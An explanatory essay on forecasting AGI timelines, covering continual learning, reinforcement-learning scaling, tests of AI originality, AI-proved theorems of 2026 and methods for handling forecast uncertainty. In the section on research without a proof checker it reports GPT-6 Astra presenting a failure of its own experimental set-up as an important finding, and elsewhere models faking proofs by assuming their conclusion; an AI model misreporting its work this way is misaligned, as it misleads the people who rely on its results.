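Patel finds the clearest support for his third premise in robotics. A person with very little practice can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work, so the hardware is good enough. Robots lack a person's ability to learn, so developers have to go into a thousand different homes to collect examples of people picking up dishes and folding laundry.

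Office and laboratory work has the same problem on a smaller scale. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her recent work had involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to solve it. Patel agreed that it could, but thought that most jobs consist of such small tasks, and that it would never be worth building one training pipeline for how a particular lab prepares its slides and another for the lab's next task.

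The companies' spending is weaker evidence. If a company can earn back within a year what it spends on teaching a model Excel, the training makes sense even if the company expects human-like learning in three years. It also pays only once, since every copy of the model gets the skill. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. His argument is stronger for skills specific to one workplace, but companies mostly do not train models in those skills beforehand, so their spending is little evidence of when AI will learn them.

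Some of Patel's opponents say companies are training models in narrow skills so that AI can do AI research, and that automated researchers will then solve continual learning. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But AI could help bring AGI sooner without solving the problem alone. By autumn 2026 METR had concluded that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, although the models still lacked the ability Patel describes.

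### Ord's millionfold estimate

Companies train many of these skills into models through reinforcement learning. Patel doubts that this can keep improving models as reliably as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. He cites *How Well Does RL Scale?*, in which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next.

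Ord started from two graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much training compute. A later graph for o3 fits this, with a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

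To convert this into GPT generations, Ord noted that each generation up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Two earlier studies had found that a model needs about 1,000 times as much compute when answering to match the gain from 100 times as much training compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering does, the same gain takes 1,000², or a million, times as much reinforcement learning compute.

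Early increases in reinforcement learning cost little because companies had started with so little of it. Going from o1 to o3 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning, which on Ord's illustrative figures raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, as xAI appeared to by July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5 ((1 + 10) / 2). In the November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allows for "another jump or two" in reasoning before cheap scaling ends.

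The estimate assumes that a pattern in a few graphs from one company, mostly about one mathematics competition, holds for AI abilities in general. One of the two studies behind the conversion used board games. Ord also assumes that training methods don't improve. If effective compute for reinforcement learning grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate for leading models overall in Epoch AI's data, a millionfold increase would take about six years. Reinforcement learning may not improve that fast, but with even a rough allowance for better methods, the requirement is far off rather than impossible.

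Ord's result supports Patel's doubts about training every skill by brute force, but it does not establish when continual learning will arrive, since that might come from a different method. Ord expected further gains to come mainly from letting models use more compute on each task, which would make them more expensive to run.

### Whether a new method means a long wait

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts which limitations kept the AI of 2025 from automating most cognitive labour. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) found that scaling up compute had driven much of the past progress on these limitations, including poor adaptability, but they were uncertain how much of the remaining progress would need new research.

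AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* draws mainly on interviews with people who thought that scaling language models would be enough for AGI, so it cannot show how common that view is among experts. Even so, some interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, and AISI notes that current systems arguably have no natural way to learn continually on their own.

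Even if they are right that AI needs a new method, Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the wait could be short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts more than another t years is T / (T + t). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before he wrote, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine, by 2035. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

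He expects the real wait to be shorter, because AI has far more researchers than it used to. He also thinks companies would exploit a new method quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance of the transformer's size takes more than 27 years, and it cannot be used to predict what that advance will be. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes reasoning models, which did not bring continual learning. His argument works against people who think they can stop worrying about AGI because it requires a new method, but Patel does not think that. Alexander's median of 2035 falls within the period in which Patel expects human-level learning.

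Others expect no single breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, developers update their models monthly, then weekly, then daily, using more and more data from real work, until AI-assisted research finds something better. According to the reply to Patel's December essay, training on enough different tasks might also teach a model to handle unfamiliar ones, taking notes as it goes, much as training on enough text gave models common sense. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, believes that no change to the later stages of training can turn a language model into a real continual learner. If he is right, better notes and more frequent updates will not produce the kind of learning Patel wants.

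An *AI 2027* author replying to the June essay gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. The author thought the problem might well take until 2032 at the normal pace of research, but expected automated research to be much faster. If research ran at twice the normal pace throughout, Patel's 5 to 10 years would shrink to 2.5 to 5. METR found roughly that speedup at Anthropic in 2026, but it was for improvement on well-specified tasks, and nobody has yet specified continual learning well.

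### Forty per cent of freelance projects

Patel also wrote that if models could work like people, companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for them, but AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. That overstates the gap, since by the end of 2025 OpenAI's revenue alone was only three orders of magnitude below Erdil's estimate of what remote-capable workers earn. Revenue also depends on price and on how fast customers adopt AI, so testing models directly on paid work gives better evidence of what they can do.

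*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Trained human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

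*AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Under new conditions, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for other models. According to The Decoder, each project also got up to 24 hours of computing time and more than 30 professional applications. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

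Part of the rise to 16.1% came from the better set-up, as Ord's emphasis on using more compute per task would suggest. But Fable 5.2's score is still remarkable, because every agent had scored close to zero on the same test thirteen months earlier. It shows that models can do a good deal of skilled paid work without continual learning, much more than Patel's experience with transcripts would suggest.

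The index does not test learning on the job, so an AI could score 100% even if it did not improve over six months of work for the same client. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people, and they made sure each brief contained everything the worker needs to know. Finishing one project gives an agent no advantage on the next. Clients tend to send work to a stranger when it is easy to describe, so an employee's accumulated knowledge matters least on these projects.

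In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models may have failed because they lacked experience on the job, which would support Patel, or because they had poor judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas and settled for first attempts, which a brilliant newcomer would not do even without that experience. The test cannot distinguish the two explanations because it did not give the models months at Epoch in which to improve.

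### Continual learning in late 2026

People at AI companies have disagreed about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares Patel's view. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

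Most of the progress so far has been in memory outside the weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes in-context learning and memory features as already in wide use, and changes to the weights after deployment as still under research. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports one such experiment, in which a model with 27 billion parameters examined its own graded mistakes in mathematics and edited its weights directly. It then scored 6.6 percentage points higher on 490 problems it had not seen. The model learned without a training run, but it depended on graded answers, which few jobs supply.

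Research on Patel's robotics example has also advanced. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) that adjusts while a robot is planning, for example if an object weighs less than expected. This is adaptation to a changed situation. A robot that learned a new household chore this way would be much stronger evidence of learning on the job.

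Patel had not changed his mind by August 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeats the saxophone argument and treats continual learning as still to come. He gave no new date, but said that solving it would make today's safety checks inadequate, because a model that changes every day has no finished version to test before release.

### What would count as a pass

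Patel expects a company to announce continual learning well before AI learns as people do. Such an announcement should hardly change his forecast, since he would expect it whether human-level learning was two years away or ten. A more useful test, from his June essay, is whether an AI video editor he hired would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

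A fair version of the test needs a control, because developers will release better models during those six months and an improvement might have nothing to do with the job. The tester should therefore give the same new assignments to the experienced AI and a fresh copy of the same model. The experienced copy should do clearly better, and should still be good at what it could do before. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly argue for judging these systems over time instead of treating them as fixed.

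The tester should also hire a human editor on the same day, give both editors the same feedback and count how many corrections each needs. Engineers should not build special training tasks for the AI during the test. If the AI matches the human after about as many corrections, and other AIs do the same in accounts departments and laboratories, it has passed Patel's test. If it matches the human only after a hundred times as many, it has the partial version of on-the-job learning that he expects first.

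## Original discovery as the missing capability

Somebody else already knows most of what an employee learns on the job. Researchers also have to discover things that nobody knows, and some sceptics think this ability separates today's AI from AGI. In 2025 two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, debated this at length in writing in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* In autumn 2026 AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

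The two men were forecasting a system that does almost anything better than people, which is stronger than AGI as defined here. Demski began by giving a 50% to 60% chance that such a system would arrive within about five years. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would produce one by 2030.

### Having an idea and having a new one

Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind depends on algorithmic ideas, much as a bridge depends on engineering and not just a supply of steel. Evolution found the ideas behind the human mind through an enormous search with very rich feedback. Natural selection could favour a small genetic change even if its benefit appeared only after a brain had developed for twenty years. AI training gives feedback mostly on short tasks with clear results, so Benson-Tilsen expects it to produce systems that are excellent at such tasks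 and weak elsewhere.

In his view researchers have found few of these ideas, and the success of language models is poor evidence that they have found the rest. The models learned from finished work, such as published proofs, which leave out the false starts, so they got very little data on how people discover things. Benson-Tilsen argues that when a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people should conclude not only that the model is more intelligent than they thought, as they already do, but also that the task required less intelligence. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

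Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker reaches it independently instead of copying it. He thinks AI lacks the ability to form such ideas, though every child has it. Small children work out for themselves what a chair is and attach the word later, although billions of people had the concept before them. Most originary ideas are old in this way, but a new idea has to be originary because there is nobody to copy it from.

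Discovery is an awkward litmus test because a new result does not always contain a new idea. Demski points out that a calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The answer is new, but nobody would call the calculator creative. A tester needs a standard for what counts as an idea, and neither man gave a precise one.

### Demski's case for a shorter wait

Demski agreed that the models of 2025 did badly on unfamiliar problems. He could have a long, accurate conversation with one about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. He blamed this partly on training, which had taught models to satisfy a request rather than admit they could not.

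He expected developers to overcome such failures because they had changed methods before when old ones stalled. A model that only imitates text is limited to what people can write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which raised the limit again to what developers can test, including performance far above their own.

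Demski also argued that AI does not have to be original to bring AGI closer. He thinks AI research has long had more ideas than people to implement them. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take thirty years and several generations of graduate students to build. An AI that could search all published ideas and turn them into working code would let people try such designs quickly, and people could supply the originality.

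Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would more than double the speed of research towards AGI. He thought most researchers never have the kind of idea that matters, and that giving them ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But their task was to make a training script run faster, and Benson-Tilsen was talking about ideas he thought AI companies were not looking for.

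### The premise each side could not support

Demski assumed that models were already slightly creative and would become more so. His main evidence was an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had merely attached a label to concepts it already had. Demski eventually conceded that even his argument about faster research might depend on models having some creativity, since AI with none might not bring the wave of innovation he expected. By then he had lowered his probability to about 30%.

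Benson-Tilsen assumed that the missing ideas are deep and hard to find. When Demski asked where this assumption came from, he answered that "fundamentally it's priors". In an earlier essay, he gave a median date of about 2075 for AGI but admitted that he had almost no idea how much more understanding it requires. Demski objected that the size of a typical advance varies greatly between fields. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times as fast through effort alone, and nobody had shown that progress towards AGI would be different.

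The essay suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which give the time until a certain number of events have happened if they arrive at random at a steady average rate. Demski counted a major change in training methods about once every two years. Suppose that the deeper ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind arrive once every ten years. The chance of getting enough of them within five years is then:

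| Ideas still needed | One idea every 2 years | One idea every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 39% |
| 2 | 71% | 9% |
| 3 | 46% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.02% |

Demski's 30% is consistent with AGI still needing three or four ideas of the common kind, and Benson-Tilsen's 4% with it needing two or three of the rare kind. The number of missing ideas plays the same role as the compute requirement in Cotra's model, and nobody has measured either.

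### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would separate discovery from copying. According to Kanchwala's article on his forecast, Hassabis would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, so he presumably expects a system to be able to pass this test by about 2029.

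The date is well chosen, because most of what general relativity needed existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. But Einstein did not yet see that gravity could be the curvature of space and time, and he did not learn the mathematics he needed until 1912, from his friend Marcel Grossmann. In 1911 he calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight and got half the value his finished theory gives.

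Those numbers would make the test easy to score. Examiners could check whether the equations a system derived give the full bending of starlight and the extra motion of Mercury.

Keeping out later knowledge would be much harder. A scan of an 1890 textbook may include a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give a reprint the date of the original. The later stages of training are just as risky, because modern people write the practice problems and rate the answers. If they prefer answers that sound right to them, they teach the system some modern physics. Generating extra training text with a modern model would spoil the test completely. One precaution is to question the system about unrelated events after 1911, such as the First World War. If it knows about them, it may know about relativity too.

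The examiners could also give away the answer. If they asked for a theory in which gravity curves spacetime, they would supply the central idea. Even asking about Mercury's orbit would be a large hint, because in 1911 nobody knew which open puzzles in physics called for a new theory of gravity. Astronomers had explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by finding another planet, Neptune, and some had looked for an unseen planet near Mercury. A fair examiner would ask for progress on the physics of gravity and let the system decide what to work on and which of its answers was best. If examiners ran it ten thousand times and picked the attempt that looked most like Einstein's theory, they would be supplying the judgement that the test is meant to measure.

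A failure would be hard to interpret. The writing that survives from before 1912 is a small fraction of what today's models train on, so the system might fail for lack of data. To rule that out, testers would need to show that it could at least solve the ordinary physics problems of its day. Almost every physicist of 1911 would also have failed, so a system could fail this test and still meet Shane Legg's standard for "minimal AGI".

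Epoch AI has tried something similar on a small scale, with machine learning in place of physics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which AI agents try to match the gains from a discovery in a recent paper they have never seen. The first paper Epoch used introduced a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

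InnovationEval measures what Benson-Tilsen calls originary thinking, since the idea was new to the agents but not to the world. An agent could use any method that worked as well as the original, so there was no need to compare ideas. But the test covers a single discovery, and Epoch picked one that had succeeded. Many researchers were looking for better training methods at the time, and most did not find this one. An agent that reached 15% in one project may not be far behind a typical researcher with the same time and budget, but Epoch would have to run that comparison to find out.

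### The theorems of 2026

Meanwhile, mathematics had become the field where AI made the most discoveries. De Toffoli and Duede list the main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: in May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős; in September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow; and in October, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

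On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture is about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem.

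Of these, VP ≠ VNP shows most clearly who contributed what. It concerns how many additions and multiplications a formula needs. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains it with two formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both formulas add up a product for every way of choosing one number from each row without using a column twice, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs.

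That small difference makes the permanent much harder to compute with any known method. For a table with 30 rows, a computer can find the determinant in roughly 27,000 steps (30³). The best known method for the permanent takes about 30 billion (30 × 2³⁰), and each additional row more than doubles that. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no shortcut exists. His conjecture implies that VP, the class of formulas that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute, differs from VNP, a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent. Proving that they differ means ruling out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of, which is why the problem stayed open for 47 years.

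According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. The paper names Claude as its only author.

People had still done a good deal of work beforehand. Valiant had posed the question precisely. Other mathematicians had spent decades learning which approaches failed, and had built Lean and its library of checked results. Anthropic's staff had trained the model, and somebody had decided that the problem was worth working on. But according to Anthropic, Claude came up with the mathematical argument.

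### New concepts or a recombination of old ones

Demski predicted in 2025 that AI would eventually have to invent new abstractions to keep improving at proving theorems. He supposed that Benson-Tilsen expected models to keep improving by memorising more ways of proving things. It is surprisingly hard to tell from the 2026 results who was right.

The clearest support for Demski comes from Tom Gur of Cambridge. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Gur considers the VP ≠ VNP result far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. He also sees it as a powerful tool for studying why some computations are hard, although mathematicians don't yet know how widely it applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford expects that the more famous question of whether P equals NP will again need new methods.

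The two companies released their proofs about four hours apart, and the arguments share some ideas but differ at key steps. If two separate systems arrived at the same ideas, anyone who could combine enough of the existing literature might have reached them too. Such ideas would fall within what Demski calls the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. But people also arrive at the same new ideas independently, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did when they invented calculus.

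The Riemann proof is even harder to judge. It is 17 million lines of Lean, more than 230 times as many as Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading those pages at thirty a day would take almost 23 years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

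A proof like that could be a vast accumulation of routine steps, or it could contain new concepts that nobody has yet identified. Its length doesn't show which, because either kind could run to millions of lines. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to put more effort into "proof digestion", turning a first proof into one that people can understand. If they shorten this one drastically, there will still be some doubt about whether the key idea came from Claude or from the people who shortened it. Alpöge's part in the proof also makes credit harder to assign. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which suggests that he contributed more at the start.

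The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem looks more like an extension of known work. In a finite-dimensional space with complex numbers, every linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every continuous linear transformation of a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the origin alone or the whole space. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that Claude's example is a transformation with no such subspace. People had found counterexamples decades earlier in Banach spaces, which need not have angles, so the idea of building one was old, although nobody had managed it in a Hilbert space.

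De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematics has lost nothing to AI, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This reasonably describes what mathematicians want from a proof, and it explains why many of them were unhappy with a Riemann proof that nobody can read. But it has little bearing on what AI can do. If a machine designed a drug that cured a disease, patients would recover even if no chemist could explain why. A forecaster wants to know whether AI can solve problems that people could not, but under this definition of proof, the answer would depend on how well people understood the solution.

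At the other extreme, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a mistake. The comparison is apt, but it should make a forecaster more cautious, because AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go, even though Move 37 was original and better than what a human expert would have played.

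### Research without a proof checker

AI models look much less capable in Epoch AI's tests on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have sent every submission back for revision. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

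In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, when a careful student would have suspected the set-up first.

By November the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached an average of 82%, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Hong also found that models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

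The same family of models could prove the Riemann hypothesis and fail at this, perhaps largely because Lean can check proofs with almost no computation. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of finding the right approach to a hard problem. If it makes 50,000 attempts and a computer rejects every wrong one, it has a 99% chance of ending up with a correct answer. Now suppose the model is just as good at coming up with ideas but has to judge its own attempts, and that it recognises every correct one but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 1% of the attempts it accepts will be correct.

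On this explanation, AI lacks judgement more than originality in ordinary research. This fits Epoch's finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks and Demski's claim that the new training methods raise AI to whatever level developers can test. Lean also removes the fault that Demski complained of in 2025, because it rejects any proof that assumes its own conclusion.

InnovationEval is a problem for this explanation, because its agents could measure whether an idea worked. But each measurement required training a model, so they could make far fewer attempts than a system that only has to run a proof checker. Their low score may reflect how few attempts they could make, a shortage of good ideas, or both. Running the test again with a hundred times the budget would help separate the two.

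### Scoring the prediction

Benson-Tilsen did commit himself to some predictions. In the debate he listed three things that language models would probably not do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as the ones human mathematicians devise;
- do insightful science on their own;
- perform as well as the models of the time after training on 300 times less data (he later thought 1,000 or 3,000 times would have been a better figure).

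The theorems of 2026 have no bearing on the prediction about data. The prediction about concepts still stands, because a proof is not a concept and Benson-Tilsen asked for many concepts. If other mathematicians come to use ideas from the VP ≠ VNP proof in their own work, that would be a first example. The theorems weigh most against the prediction about "insightful science". A sceptic told of the VP ≠ VNP result in 2025 would probably have accepted it as insightful science, and a reader who now excludes it because Valiant chose the question is adding a condition that was not in the list.

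He also wrote that an AI's performance could have any two of three qualities, but not all three. It could be interesting (new and useful), superhuman, or general (reflecting an understanding that carries over to other fields). The Riemann proof is interesting and superhuman, so it refutes him only if the understanding behind it is also general. Claude's results cover number theory, the theory of computation and infinite-dimensional geometry, which is a wide range for a mathematician. However, all three fields share a proof checker, and Epoch's tests suggest that the ability does not yet carry over to work without one.

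AI has therefore solved a great open problem, the test that most people would have set in 2025. It was a badly specified test for AGI, as were the older ones that treated chess or a good score on ARC-AGI's puzzles as a sign of general ability. A famous conjecture comes with an exact statement, a long literature and a way of recognising a correct answer. The physicists of 1911 had no such statement. Einstein had to decide that gravity was the problem, imagine what a solution might look like and keep going for years despite calculations that came out wrong. Mathematicians also do this kind of work when they invent a theory or pose a new conjecture, but Claude could settle these three problems without it.

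The effect on a forecast depends on which of the missing ideas AI can now supply. If AI can help find the algorithmic ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI requires, they will arrive faster than they did when only people looked for them. Raising the rate from one such idea a decade to one every two years would raise the chance of finding two within five years from 9% to 71%. Proving theorems is indirect evidence of the ability to find these ideas, since no proof checker can confirm that a new learning algorithm will lead to AGI. InnovationEval measures that ability more directly, and by October 2026 the best agents had reached 15% of one human result on it.

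## How each method handles what it cannot calculate

Nobody knows how many ideas AGI still needs or how much compute it will take, so anyone forecasting a date has to account for that uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model, such as how fast compute will grow. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right quantities at all. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of compute supplies, better figures for compute will not make the forecast accurate. The definition of AGI can also be uncertain, and two people who share a model and all its numbers will still give different dates if they mean different things by AGI.

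Calculation copes well with parameter uncertainty. For a missing quantity or a vague endpoint, forecasters have to rely on judgement.

### When only the numbers are in doubt

Compute extrapolation estimates the years to AGI by dividing the remaining compute gap, in orders of magnitude, by the orders of magnitude gained each year, so an error in the compute requirement alone has a limited effect. As with the biological anchors, a difference of three orders of magnitude moves the date by about 5.4 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and by 2.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

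If the growth rate is uncertain as well, the answer is one uncertain quantity divided by another. Suppose a forecaster's best guesses are a gap of 12 orders and growth of 0.8 orders a year, or about 6.3-fold. The gap might be three orders smaller or larger, and growth might be 0.4 orders slower or faster. The years to AGI are then:

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Growth of 0.4 orders a year | Growth of 0.8 | Growth of 1.2 |
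|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |

The estimates span 7.5 years when growth is fixed at 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and 30 years when both inputs are uncertain. For a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, growth that is 0.4 orders a year faster than expected brings the date forward by 5 years, but growth that is slower by the same amount delays it by 15. This is one reason timelines tend to peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates.

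The tail can be so long that the average wait is infinite, which makes an average date meaningless. Suppose the forecaster models the growth rate with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0.8 orders a year. This gives a small probability to growth near zero. At 0.01 orders a year the wait is 1,200 years, and at 0.001 it is 12,000. Each time growth falls to a tenth, the wait becomes ten times as long, but the probability of growth that slow falls only to about a tenth. Each such step therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps.

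A forecaster can get a finite average by ruling out very slow growth, but the average then depends on the cut-off. If all rates between 0.4 and 1.2 are equally likely, the average wait is about 16.5 years. Widening the range to between 0.04 and 1.56 raises the average to about 29 years, but the median is 15 years in both cases. For this reason, forecasters usually run simulations in which they draw a value for each input thousands of times, calculate a date from each draw and report the median.

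A simulation includes only the uncertainty that the forecaster puts into it. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's biological anchors report for leaving some out. The report used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single values for how fast compute gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. Hobbhahn thought both rates should be distributions that change over time, and that the model was overconfident without them.

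Hobbhahn also changed the values. He assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, instead of every 2 to 3.5, and that a model needs about a third of the brain's computation, instead of Cotra's ten times the brain's. Together with smaller weights on the evolution and genome anchors, these changes moved the median from 2052 to 2036. A more aggressive version gave 2032.

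Hobbhahn's personal forecast at the time was 2041, which included extra years for wars, pandemics, economic crises and whatever else the model left out. By December 2023 he had changed it to 2030 or earlier, so he came to think the extra years had moved his forecast in the wrong direction. Probability distributions would also have missed the actual rate of algorithmic progress, unless they were very wide. Algorithms went on to improve about threefold a year, which halves the compute needed every seven or eight months, while even his aggressive version assumed a halving time of 1 to 1.3 years.

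### When the model may lack a quantity

Cotra's error seems to have been mostly in the numbers. Astral Codex Ten concludes that most of the assumptions critics attacked have held up, although the forecast date was about twenty years too late. Other models' assumptions may not hold up as well, and running a simulation cannot reveal a missing variable.

Suppose a simulation gives a 50% chance that developers will have enough compute for AGI by year 15. Suppose AGI also needs an idea that could appear at any time, regardless of compute, and has an even chance of appearing within 20 years. The idea has a 41% chance of appearing by year 15, so the true chance of AGI by that year is about 20%. With 100 simulated futures, the 50% figure has a sampling error of about five percentage points. Simulating 10,000 futures reduces that error to half a percentage point but doesn't correct for the missing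 idea. Titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model made much the same point.

Omitting a quantity can also make a forecast too late. Cotra's model left out AI's contribution to AI research, and when Davidson added it, his median moved ten years earlier. Karnofsky could defend biological anchors as a way to bound the date partly because he never assumed the model was complete.

Forecasters who doubt their model often combine its forecast with another model's. In 2023 Erdil gave only even odds that a compute model captured most of what mattered. Suppose such a model gives a 50% chance of AGI by year 13, and the alternative, perhaps based on how long other technologies took to arrive, gives 10%. The combined chance is 30% with equal weights (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%) and 42% with 80% of the weight on the compute model.

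The median can shift by many years. If the compute model reaches 80% by year 30, while the alternative keeps the same yearly chance and reaches 22%, an equal mixture of the two passes 50% at about year 30, which is 17 years later than the compute model alone.

The weight is a judgement, because data about chips cannot show whether chips are enough, but it should still change with evidence. If an event is three times as likely under the compute model as under the alternative, seeing it happen shifts equal weights to 75% and 25% and raises the 30% chance to 40%. Such updates are difficult because the alternative is often little more than a feeling that something is missing, which gives no specific predictions for next year.

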